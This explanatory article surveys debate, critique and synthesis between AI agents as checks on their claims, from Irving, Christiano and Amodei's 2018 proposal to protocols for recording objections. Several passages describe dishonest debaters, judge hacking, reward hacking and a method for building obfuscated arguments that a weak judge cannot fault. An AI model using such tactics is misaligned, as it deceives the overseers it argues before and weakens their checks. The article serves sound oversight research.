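# Challenge and synthesis between AI agents: can counter-arguments and reconciliation check what agents assert?

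## What does it mean for one AI agent to challenge another, or to ask for a synthesis?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that works through a task in steps and can exchange messages with other programs. When several agents share a task, one agent's output becomes another's starting point, so mistakes can carry over. Some designers therefore add a step in which one agent argues against what another has asserted, or in which an agent writes a position meant to reconcile the two. They hope this step will reject false assertions and let true ones through. Much of the research goes back to a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei to have two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, though much of the newer work uses no judge.

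A claim is a statement that an agent makes and that can be right or wrong. A challenge is a message that argues against another agent's claim or offers a competing one. A synthesis is a position meant to reconcile conflicting claims. Either an agent in the dispute or a third agent may write it.

Suppose agent A has patched a function that averages a list of numbers, and asserts that the patch works for every input. Agent B challenges this by pointing out that the function fails on an empty list. The function divides the sum of the numbers by how many there are, so an empty list makes it divide by zero and crash. Anyone can check this by running the function on an empty list. A synthesis then narrows A's claim to say that the patch works for every list with at least one number in it.

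The same exchange could have gone badly. Suppose B had wrongly objected that the patch fails on negative numbers. An agent told to reconcile the two might settle on "works for lists of positive numbers", which drops a true and useful part of A's claim merely because B disputed it. Or it might settle on "works for all normal inputs", which A and B can both accept because nobody can test it. *From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) sorts agents' messages into fourteen labelled moves and defines a synthesis as a summary of the group's apparent position. Such a summary can be accurate even when the group is wrong. It can also be incomplete. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes discussions that lose facts and reduce differences of viewpoint on the way to consensus.

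### Four jobs for one message

B's message about the empty list could serve four purposes. It flags an error. It may lead A to correct the error by adding a line that handles the empty list. It may help a judge (the person or model that reads an exchange and decides which claim is right) reject the patch. If the team ships the patch anyway, the message records B's dissent, so whoever investigates the crash knows where to look.

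A message can succeed at one of these and fail at another. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reproduces a real exchange much like the one about the patch. A model had written a program for a programming contest, and for the input 0 the program printed 4 where the right answer was 1. A second model, acting as critic, correctly said that the program failed on that input, though it misreported the output as 0. The judge, a third model, wrote out a table of test cases that wrongly showed the program as having a special branch for zero, and approved the program with a stated confidence of 0.99. In another exchange, the critic's objection did help the judge. The critic correctly objected that a program accepted requests that no solution could meet, and the judge built a test input that neither agent had tried, traced the code on it, and rejected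 the program.

Flagging an error is also different from correcting it, and a team of agents could speak up freely yet correct very little. *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026), a study of agents that generate scientific hypotheses, labels each demand in a challenge by whether the reply answers it, concedes it, meets it in part, or drops it. An agent that admits the error but offers no replacement has met the demand in part. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports separate rates for withholding dissent, reconsidering after seeing dissent, and moving towards the correct answer.

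Prakash built a system that recorded dissent in a minority report in 98% of its sessions, while single agents and ordinary multi-agent discussions produced no such reports. Its decisions scored 8.24 out of 10, against 8.84 for a single agent, and it used about 62 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A language model did the scoring, so the size of that gap should be treated with some caution, and the system did beat the single agent on five tasks that required combining scattered information. Even so, a system can keep a good record of objections and still make a worse decision. An empty record also doesn't prove that everyone agreed. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal states of agents that had yielded to a majority and found that they still represented the premise behind their original answer while stating the majority's. The paper cautions that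 representing a premise is not the same as believing it.

### Who decides

Researchers have studied three main arrangements, and the difference that matters most between them is who has the last word.

In a debate, two agents argue opposing sides and a judge decides, so neither debater has to persuade the other. Experimenters usually assign the sides, so that one debater must defend a falsehood, which strikes many people as perverse. At a 2023 workshop, an audience member asked the researcher Samuel Bowman why the agents could not argue for what they believe, as authors and peer reviewers do. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, replied that we can usually trust that a person who wants to argue for something believes it, but that we should not assume this of a language model. On this view, a criminal trial is the better comparison, because everyone's motives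 there are somewhat suspect.

The second arrangement has a proposer, which gives an answer, and a critic, which assesses or attacks it. Agent A and agent B are arranged this way. In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, the critic may agree or disagree with the proposer, and a judge then rules on the proposer's answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, also used a judge, and tried two instructions for the critic. One told it to confirm correct solutions and object only to material flaws, and the other told it to present the strongest evidence against whatever the proposer wrote. Without a judge, the proposer decides what to do about the criticism, which is convenient but makes it the judge of its own mistakes.

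In multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own, and in most versions vote at the end. Despite the name, there are usually no assigned sides and no separate judge, so the group decides. If A and a third agent both think the patch works and only B has thought of the empty list, B has to persuade one of them or lose the vote, however good its counterexample is.

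### Why the judge is weak and the answers are known

Most of the interest in judged debate comes from the problem of scalable oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined this as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. A supervisor who could solve the task alone would have little need for a debate. Judged debate is still a research programme. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI lab using such a protocol in production.

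Researchers imitate this situation with a weak judge, meaning one less able at the task than the agents it judges. They can either hide information from the judge, for instance by letting the debaters read a story and showing the judge only the passages they quote, or pair a strong model with a weaker one. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles that test abstract reasoning, Elasky and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro argue before Gemini 3 Flash. The debater could solve 62.5% of the puzzles alone and the judge 12.5%. The choice of method affects how to interpret a good result, because if debate helps a judge who cannot see the story, part of the benefit may come simply from being shown the relevant passages.

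The usual comparison is consultancy, in which one agent, the consultant, argues for one answer and nobody opposes it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people face the same setup in everyday life when they decide whether to accept what one model has told them. In many experiments the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, but in "open" consultancy it picks its own answer.

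All of this requires questions whose answers the experimenter already knows, because without an answer key the experimenter can't tell whether a judge was persuaded by a good argument or fooled by a bad one. The original idea was to have experts check the answers. In an illustration that Bowman and colleagues took from Ajeya Cotra, people without medical training try to get reliable medical advice out of a model, and clinicians evaluate the result only at the end. Bowman and colleagues then replaced the experts with exam questions that already had an answer key, which is cheaper, and most later work has done the same.

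The answer key can be wrong, though, and debate is unusually sensitive to such errors. Elasky and colleagues' automated review of BigCodeBench, a popular set of 1,140 programming tasks, flagged a quality problem in 646 of them. One task asked for a series of dates with both ends included, but its test expected nine dates for 1 to 10 January and failed programs that returned ten. A critic can truthfully object that a sound program will fail such a test, and the experimenter will score the critic as right. Debate may also not transfer beyond code and puzzles, which have answer keys, to the research plans and policy questions that people most want checked, which often have none. Elasky and colleagues present that transfer as a hypothesis.

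### Prompted to argue or trained to

Most of these experiments prompt an existing model to argue, whereas the 2018 proposal was about training. Bowman and colleagues noted that prompting can approximate a debate, but that the full protocol needs a training objective that sets the two sides against each other.

In the training runs that Kenton and colleagues published in 2026, the judge votes eight times on each exchange. If six votes go to the proposer, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25, and both rewards are used to train the model that plays the two roles. The answer key is used only to measure progress, not to set rewards, because anyone who had a key for the real task would train on it directly. The model therefore learns to win votes, which it can do by being right or by judge hacking, which means exploiting the judge's systematic errors, such as a preference for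 long messages. A prompted model may exploit those errors by chance, but training rewards a model each time it does so. Results from prompted agents, whether good or bad, are therefore rather weak evidence about trained ones.

### When a check is worth having

A challenge or synthesis works as a check if the same judge or agents do better with it than without it, using comparable resources. Published studies have made mistakes with each part of this test.

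To tell whether challenge helps, we have to count both the false claims that get accepted and the true claims that get rejected. A critic that objects to everything will catch every false claim but will also object to every true one, and critics do invent errors. In one transcript from Elasky and colleagues, the critic traced a correct program by hand, forgot a step that lowers a counter, and said the program gave the wrong output. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace. Accuracy alone can also hide a judge's failure to catch errors. If 70% of answers are correct, a judge who approves everything scores 70% without catching any of the wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues therefore score judges separately on correct and incorrect answers and average the two scores.

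Whether debate helps also depends on what it is compared with. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every task they tried, but warned that consultancy was probably a weak opponent because their consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time. They wrote that strong evidence for debate would be a clear win over the judge answering alone, which they did not find on all tasks.

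Differences in computation cause the most confusion where there is no judge. Three agents talking for three rounds make nine calls to a model, while a single agent makes one, so the fairer comparison is with one model that answers nine times independently and takes a vote. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), teams of small language models beat a single agent by 6.6 percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but had no advantage over a vote among nine independent answers. This was true even though the agents did correct one another. Teams of mixed models overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities they started with.

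Even nine answers may be too few for a fair match, since agents in a discussion also spend tokens reading each other. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how many independent answers cost as much as a discussion among K agents over T rounds:

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here r is the share of one answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads in the prompt, and the formula assumes that agents reread only the previous round. With three agents, three rounds and r at one half, k is 15. Two methods can rarely be matched exactly on every resource they use, so *PACE* uses a one-sided rule. Discussion gets credit only if it beats a baseline without communication that used at least as many resources. If a baseline without communication does as well while using no more, that is enough to reject the claim that discussion helped. In an audit of nine published studies, Sajjadi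 Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer and could also be compared with repeated sampling. The advantage disappeared against repeated sampling in 53 of them.

The same control is needed when agents argue before a judge, and there the result can be the opposite. To test whether their critic helped only because it added computation, Elasky and colleagues replaced it with a second independent advocate on the programming tasks. For the model pair on which the critic had helped, the extra advocate did not close the gap.

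## How do agent protocols write down a challenge and its outcome?

Some protocols require a label on each message and specify which replies each label allows. Anyone counting how many objections were right, and what became of them, can then find the objections without the guesswork that an ordinary transcript requires. In an ordinary transcript, "Have you thought about empty lists?" might be a challenge or an idle question. If agent A's next message is about something else, a reader can't tell whether A conceded the point, rejected it or overlooked it.

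### From labels to commitments

KQML (1994) and FIPA-ACL (2002) were message languages for an earlier generation of software agents. Each message had a "performative", a word for what the message does, such as asking or asserting, separate from its content. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 18 agent protocols in *Beyond Message Passing*. They write that the two older languages had rich formal meanings but depended on hand-built vocabularies and were often too brittle for open-ended work.

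Labels let a reader see that B's message is an objection, but they don't require A to answer it. Formal argument dialogues add that requirement. In Henry Prakken's 2006 system, a speaker can claim something, ask why, give reasons ("since"), ask a question, concede or retract, and each move permits only certain replies. Suppose A claims that the patch works for every list. B may concede this, question it, claim the opposite or ask why. If B asks why, A must give reasons or retract the claim, and B can then challenge those reasons in the same way.

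These systems also keep a commitment store, a public list of the statements each speaker currently stands behind. Claiming a statement or giving it as a reason adds it to the speaker's list, conceding adds the opponent's statement, and retracting removes one. The store is the main thing the rules add to free text, where A can assert that the patch works for every list and three messages later write as though it had only meant lists with numbers in them, and nobody may notice. With a commitment store, the first statement stays on A's list until A retracts it. In *Risk Agoras*, McBurney and Parsons (2013) describe a system they designed around 2000 for debating whether a chemical causes cancer, in which speakers must retract an assertion before they can assert the opposite.

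McBurney and Parsons also included a move for narrowing a claim. They call it "precizating", a term they took from the philosopher Arne Naess. The participant keeps the conclusion and adds a condition to the argument's premises. For example, A could add "the list contains at least one number". The added condition can't be the conclusion itself, or a participant could defend any claim by assuming it.

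Their worked example shows that the system can leave a claim's status lowered after the objection to it has been refuted. Each claim's status depends on the arguments participants have made so far. One participant asserts that a chemical causes cancer in people and cites experiments on rats. Nobody has argued against this, so its status is "confirmed". A second participant argues that the human body makes the chemical naturally and that such chemicals don't cause cancer, and the status falls to "plausible". Another then points out that rats make the chemical too and still developed cancer, which refutes the second participant's premise. The status stays at "plausible" because it depends on whether anyone has argued for the opposite conclusion, even if that argument was refuted. A critic willing to make bad arguments could therefore keep any claim except a logical tautology from being "confirmed".

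A further difficulty with language models is that someone has to decide which move each sentence makes. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, ran 192 debates on British politics under Prakken's rules and had language models sort the sentences into moves. The debaters were 13 students and nine configurations of three language models. People who read excerpts found all nine configurations more persuasive than any student. By the outcomes of the debates, however, a student ranked first and students took five of the top ten places. Each model lost only when it judged that it had conceded or retracted, so the ranking may partly measure how rarely debaters did so. The study also reports no significance tests, so its results don't establish that formal rules correct for fluent prose. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in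 *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, make the more general point that the guarantees of a formal argument system hold only if the arguments extracted from the text are accurate and complete.

Mirsky and colleagues also object to debates with a fixed number of rounds, because reaching the last round doesn't show that the exchange has achieved its purpose. Dialogue rules can define a better stopping point, which need not be agreement. Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, designed a dialogue in which an AI system explains a decision to a person. The person can query and refute, the system can support and refute, and the dialogue ends when the person runs out of queries and counterarguments and makes a move called "understand". They chose "understand" over "agree" because a person can follow the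 system's reasoning and still think it wrong. The reconciliation in the title is between the person's understanding of the system's reasoning and the reasoning itself, so it could succeed just as well for a bad decision.

### An objection that a vote cannot close

Mashayekhi (2026), in *Auditable Public Artifacts for Model-Independent Deliberation*, adapts typed messages to present-day AI agents. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document circulated at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. It is one independent researcher's experimental draft, not a standard, and it expires six months after its date of 12 August 2026. Mashayekhi doesn't claim any evidence that it makes agents more accurate. The design drew on one completed twelve-round relay among different models, a stress test that stopped in its second round, and tests of a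 single implementation. The draft is interesting for its rule about what has to happen to an objection before a group can call its decision final.

Agents publish seven types of records. Each record has a type, some content and pointers to earlier records. Agents do not publish their private reasoning. The table below shows the patch dispute with one record of each type.

| No. | Type | Content | Points to | What the draft requires |
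|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim | Agent A states that the patched function works for every list. | Nothing | A statement that others can support or challenge |
| 2 | Objection | Agent B states that the function crashes on an empty list, and marks this as blocking. | Objects to 1 | A target, and a yes or no on whether it blocks |
| 3 | Failure | The machine timed out before B's test finished. A retry is possible. | 2 | A code and a description; nobody may silently turn a failure into a success |
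| 4 | Evidence | The log of a second run shows a division by zero on an empty list. | Supports 2 | A label for the kind of source |
| 5 | Revision | A states that the function works for every list with at least one number. | Revises 1 | A new record, which leaves record 1 as it was |
| 6 | Decision | The team accepts 5. Objection 2 was right, and 5 deals with it. Still open: what to return for an empty list. Status: final. | Considers 2 and 4, decides 5 | The outcome, what became of the objections, and any unresolved issues |
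| 7 | Termination | Completed | 6 | A final decision to point to |

The source label on evidence has four possible values: an observation backed by an execution log or similar record, material from an outside source, a model's own analysis, and a hypothesis. The critic's faulty hand trace in Elasky and colleagues' transcript would have had to be labeled as a model's own analysis, so a reader would know that nobody had run the program.

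A decision that faces a blocking objection doesn't count as closed until someone has publicly recorded what became of the objection. Mashayekhi writes that majority agreement is "neither required nor sufficient" for closing it. A and a third agent may still outvote B and let the vote inform their decision, but they must also record in the decision what they did about the empty list. This seems right for testable claims. Two agents' failure to think of the empty list is weak evidence about whether the function crashes on it, and weaker still if both run on the same model. If the agents can't resolve the objection, they can mark the decision as provisional or end in deadlock with the objection recorded as open.

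This is much weaker than a veto. The agents could answer B with "empty lists never occur in practice" and close the dispute, because the draft sets no threshold for an adequate answer. It also doesn't limit who may mark an objection as blocking, so an obstructive agent could file dozens, and someone would have to deal with each one.

Each record's identifier is computed from its content, to stop anyone from changing the record unnoticed. The software writes out the record without its identifier in a fixed format, then runs the result through SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into a short code. Changing a single character of B's objection would produce a different code, and the pointers in later records would no longer match. Corrections therefore have to be new records that point back to the old ones.

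An objection can still go missing in another way. In the table, objection 2 points to claim 1, but claim 1 doesn't point back. Suppose the decision had cited only record 5. An auditor following the pointers from the decision would go from 6 to 5 to 1 and never reach the objection. The draft bars a final decision from hiding any unresolved blocking objection that can be reached this way, so the rule wouldn't cover this one. To find it, the auditor would need the whole record and would have to look for entries that no later entry cites. Mashayekhi does list omitted objections among the security threats, but the draft's promise that no objection disappears silently holds only if the decision cites the objections or the auditor checks beyond what it cites.

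A complete record also doesn't prove that anyone was right. If B had marked the false objection about negative numbers as blocking and A had conceded, the record would still satisfy every rule in the draft, though an investigator could later see where A dropped the true claim.

The draft has no record type for a synthesis either. The closest record is a revision that points to two rival claims, and the draft has no rule for comparing the revision's text with theirs.

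Protocols also differ in what a challenger must provide. Mashayekhi requires only that an objection have a statement and a target, so B could have blocked the decision without running anything, and in Prakken's system B can just ask why. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) proposes a stricter protocol for medical questions. Agents mark their stance on a specific claim as agree, disagree or extend, and an agent that disagrees must give its own ground. Agents are also told to change their answer only after seeing a more compelling ground or finding a factual error in their own reasoning. Requiring grounds should filter out bare contradiction, but it could also silence an agent that has noticed something odd and can't yet say what. It may not filter out many objections, since a language model can usually come up with some ground for almost anything.

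### Making an agent respond

Mashayekhi does not specify what an agent must do after losing an argument. Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, specify this in a system called CHAL. Each agent writes its position as a network of definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims. Every item has a strength between 0 and 1, and no item may be stronger than the weakest item it depends on. Agents take turns challenging one another's networks, and the defender must refute, concede or defer each challenge.

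A separate model, the adjudicator, then scores both sides. It rules for the criticism or the rebuttal if one leads by a set margin, and otherwise declares the dispute unresolved. If the criticism wins, the defender must weaken at least one part of its position. If the dispute is unresolved, the defender must add a note of uncertainty, and if the rebuttal wins, the position gets a boost.

Under these rules A couldn't ignore the empty list. But weakening the claim isn't enough, because a single counterexample refutes "works for every list" and the claim should be withdrawn. The boost for a successful rebuttal can also be abused, since a claim that has survived only weak objections could look stronger than it is.

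The formula for the overall strength of an agent's position has a similar problem. With the default settings, for n claims of average strength s, it is:

strength = s × n / (n + 1)

A position that rests on one claim of strength 1 gets 0.5, while a position with nine claims of strength 0.6 gets 0.54. Giovannelli and Kent want to reward broad positions. That is reasonable for CHAL's intended questions, where they think better reasoning could in principle defeat any answer. It would be a mistake for the patch, because one proof that the function works is stronger evidence than nine fairly good reasons to think it does.

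The adjudicator's standards can also affect who wins. Giovannelli and Kent had an "Empiricist" and a "Supernaturalist" agent argue about whether free will exists, with ten runs for each setting of the adjudicator. The Empiricist came out ahead when the adjudicator scored only logic or a mix of logic and duty-based ethics. The Supernaturalist came out ahead when it scored only ethics, although the Supernaturalist's arguments were similar across settings. If a protocol forces agents to revise their claims after a verdict, they will act on the adjudicator's standards even when those standards are poor.

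*HEDGE* (Abaskohi, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) has the agents settle disputes themselves. When one agent refutes another or strongly disagrees, the main discussion stops for a side discussion, which uses up one of at most fifteen rounds. The side discussion continues until the agents reach a consistent interpretation or produce an explicit resolution, and a summary then goes into a shared memory. A refutation therefore can't go unanswered, but the agent that was right can still back down to end the dispute. The paper describes this rule for the simulated debates used to train HEDGE's memory, but not for the finished system.

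In the finished system, a small trained model decides whether to store each statement, hold it back for up to two rounds or discard it. Mashayekhi's record, by contrast, is permanent. Selective storage seems to help agents answer questions. On ConflictQA, a set of questions with conflicting evidence, agents with the selective memory got 57.8% right, compared with 51.7% for agents that stored everything.

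However, the memory's training may have taught it to discard dissent. In the first stage, Abaskohi and colleagues labelled statements by whether agents later reused them, resolved a conflict with them or drew on them for the final answer. A correct objection that every agent ignored would therefore have been an example of what to discard. The second stage rewarded right answers, which may have undone some of this. A system could combine the two approaches by keeping a full record for auditors and giving the agents a selection to read.

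### What widely used protocols provide

The protocols that companies have adopted to connect their agents were built for purposes other than recording challenges. A2A (Agent2Agent), which Google released in April 2025 and more than 150 organisations now support, defines no message type for a challenge or a synthesis. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the protocol's four basic objects: a card that advertises what an agent can do, a task, a message, and the product of a task. A task can be in one of nine states, such as working, completed, failed or rejected, which track the progress of a job but not whether anyone disputes what the agent asserted. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, lists version 1.0 operations that also serve to manage jobs: sending messages, and fetching, listing, cancelling or subscribing to tasks.

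Agents can still argue over A2A, because a message can hold any text or structured data. According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, agents can also declare extensions to the protocol, so two teams could agree on an extension for exchanging Mashayekhi's records. An agent built by a third team could receive the same data, but A2A wouldn't require it to treat a blocking objection as blocking. Yuan and colleagues surveyed 18 protocols and found that this kind of gap is common. Most are getting better at delivering messages in an agreed format but offer little for clarifying or verifying what the messages mean, so developers handle that in prompts and custom code.

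A2A returns an error if an agent sends a message to a finished task, so an agent can't add a late objection to it. If agent B discovered a crash an hour after agent A's task was complete, B would have to open a new task to report it, and the old one would still be marked as completed.

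## Why might argument between two AIs favour the truth?

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) argued in *AI safety via debate* that a judge who knows less than both debaters could still reach the right answer, because each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes and the judge only has to settle the last point they disagree on.

In their game, two agents each answer a question. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge picks the agent that said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum: one agent's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from letting a falsehood pass. Unlike in most later experiments, the agents choose their own answers and may give the same one.

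The proposal depends on the conjecture that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can settle whether this holds in a particular setting. If it holds, an agent's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can. Developers could train a model to do this by having copies of it debate each other, much as the program AlphaZero learned Go by playing itself. After training, the model could answer questions without a debate.

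"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two agents, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice says that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge might have changed their mind after each of these statements. The judge hears nothing about beaches or temperatures, because each debater picks the single reply it thinks strongest. The debate therefore follows one path through a huge tree of possible arguments. An agent that abandons its proposal loses. If Alice switched to Hawaii, for example, Bob would win because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

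A debate between two AIs is like a game of Go. A novice can't tell whether an expert's opening move was good, but can count the score at the end of a game between two experts. The result is evidence about the opening only if both experts played well afterwards, just as the result of a debate is evidence about the first claim only if both AIs argued well.

### A false total

Suppose a company made 1,024 payments that add up to 51,200, and Alice claims that they add up to 51,207. The judge has time to look up one payment and do a few small sums. Alice must state a total for each half of the list, and the judge rejects her claim at once if the two totals don't add up to 51,207. If they do, at least one of them must be wrong, because the true total is 51,200. Bob, who has also added up the payments, points to a wrong half, and Alice must then split that half in the same way.

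| Step | Payments still in dispute | Alice's total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,024 | 51,207 | 51,200 |
| 1 | 512 | 25,507 | 25,500 |
| 2 | 256 | 12,817 | 12,810 |
| 3 | 128 | 6,397 | 6,390 |
| 9 | 2 | 98 | 91 |
| 10 | 1 | 50 | 43 |

After ten steps one payment is left, and the judge looks it up. Alice could have spread the extra 7 over both halves, but then Bob would have had two wrong totals to choose from. The judge has done ten additions and one look-up, and a list of a billion payments would take only thirty steps. Irving and colleagues use the same method to settle a dispute about how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number.

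This works only if Bob can tell which half contains the error. Suppose he can't add up the 512 payments in each half and has to guess. If Alice has put her whole error into one payment, Bob has a one in two chance of choosing correctly at each step, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false payment, which is no better than if the judge had checked one payment at random. If Bob misses it, the debate ends at a payment that Alice has stated correctly, and the judge accepts her false total.

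It also works only if the judge is right about the one payment left at the end. Suppose the judge would misread exactly one of the 1,024. A random audit would rarely pick that payment, but a debater who knows which one it is can steer the debate to it. A dishonest Alice would put her error there, and if Alice were honest, a dishonest Bob would keep choosing the half that contains it. A judge with a very low average error rate can therefore still give little protection.

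### What the mathematics promises

Irving and colleagues made the argument precise by replacing the human judge with a computer procedure that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the procedure answers questions alone, it can handle the class of problems called P. If one agent supplies a solution and the procedure only checks it, it can handle the larger class NP. Now let Bob reply. Alice's claim about a question q survives a debate of two statements if

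there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

where x is Alice's statement, y is Bob's reply, and H is the judge's procedure, which outputs 1 if Alice wins. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" and extends the range of problems. If the number of statements can grow polynomially too, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves is one example.

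Under the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which perfect play by the debaters gives the right answer. This assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who never miss the best move, and a judge that never departs from its procedure. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem shows that, in principle, a judge's weakness need not limit what debate can settle.

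They also found that halving can settle a dispute about a long simulation in which each state determines the next, but not about one with random events. Alice could choose random outcomes that suit her and look plausible individually, even if they are absurd together. For example, she could report a thousand coin tosses that all came up heads, and checking any single toss would reveal nothing wrong.

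### Six pixels of a digit

The 2018 paper includes one experiment, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from either four or six randomly chosen non-blank pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing one pixel at a time. One always argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, but neither could lie about a pixel. The debaters were search procedures, not trained models, and before each move they tried out 10,000 continuations, consulting the judge as they searched.

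| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar may change its story | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The best-known figures, in the last column, somewhat overstate the benefit of debate. Both digits were announced in advance, so the judge chose between two options, whereas a judge without debate chose among ten. Irving and colleagues partly made up for this by letting the liar try all nine wrong digits and counting a loss for honesty if any of them worked. The middle column is a closer comparison because the judge could name any digit and every wrong guess counted as a win for the liar. In that column, debate added 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 with six. But when the honest debater moved first with four pixels, it won only 51.0% of the time, barely better than the result with random pixels.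 Making the liar commit to a digit in advance seems to have mattered a great deal.

Most of the successful lies were of a few kinds, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect these lies worked because debaters could show only non-blank pixels. The best proof that a digit isn't an 8 is an empty spot where an 8 would have ink, and the honest debater couldn't show one. An honest debater can thus lose because the rules exclude its best evidence. The experiment also leaves out most of what makes real debates hard, because every statement in it was true and could be understood at a glance.

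### When neither side can find the flaw

Researchers at OpenAI then tried the game with people as debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters used several tricks, and the team changed the rules to block them. One trick was to say something ambiguous and choose its meaning later, once it was clear which one would help. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a remedy from their work in late 2019, called cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which doesn't know what was said after that point. A liar must then either fix all the details in advance, which gives the opponent something definite to attack, or risk a contradiction between the copy and the original.

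One trick still worked after these changes. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", which contains a fatal error that neither side can find. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it isn't prime but don't reveal its factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. Suppose Alice asserts that it is prime and splits her claim in two, saying that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that one half is false but can't say which, because he would need information about the factors that he can't get. Splitting the halves again doesn't help him. In the dispute over payments, by contrast, Bob could add up each half himself.

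Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a judge, because the judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. They were more worried about their physics questions, about things like icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. For every physics question they studied, they could construct a dishonest argument that they couldn't tell apart from an honest one. The method is roughly to start with an answer to defend and pick a related statement that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts this statement, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

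A judge can't distrust every long argument in which nobody has found a mistake, because honest arguments can also be long. In one honest physics argument from Barnes and Christiano, less than half of the argument tree had about 30 steps, and the largest disagreement about any final step was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on such steps. A dishonest critic can also attack a sound argument by saying that it must contain an error somewhere. A judge who requires critics to locate the flaw will let obfuscated falsehoods through, but one who doesn't will reject long true arguments.

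This greatly reduced what they expected of debate. With cross-examination and unlimited computing power, debaters could in theory settle problems in NEXP, an even larger class than PSPACE. But Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only answers to problems in a much smaller class, MA. These are roughly the problems for which somebody can write out a complete proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, using some random choices. They think many important decisions fall outside this class. An expert may, through long experience, be justifiably 90% sure of something yet be unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check line by line.

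### Write out everything, check one step

One reply is to accept the smaller class and reduce the work debate requires within it. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Alice writes out all her working, Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the payments example, Alice would write down all 1,024 running totals, Bob would point to the line where she added wrongly, and the judge would do that one addition.

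If the working has T steps, an honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T, only slightly more than doing the work takes. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however large T is. "Doubly efficient" means that the protocol requires little work from both the honest debater and the judge. Bob can always find Alice's error by redoing her working, so she can't hide it from him as she could with the factors of RSA-2048.

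The paper also gives a reason for having an opponent. In ordinary mathematics, a single untrusted prover can convince a much weaker checker of very difficult statements through a series of questions and answers. The main theorems behind this no longer hold when some of the steps are human judgements that nobody can express as a formula. Competition between two provers makes efficient checking possible again.

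Human judgements also vary from person to person. To deal with that, the protocol has Alice state probabilities, and each step then goes like this:

1. Alice states the probability p that a person would answer yes to the question at this step.
2. Alice gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of Bob, and Bob gets one from a separate copy of Alice. They add the two and drop any whole number. If the result is at most p, the working continues as if the answer were yes, and otherwise as if it were no.
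3. Bob may stop the debate. The judge then puts the question to many raters, and rules against Alice if the share who say yes differs too much from p.

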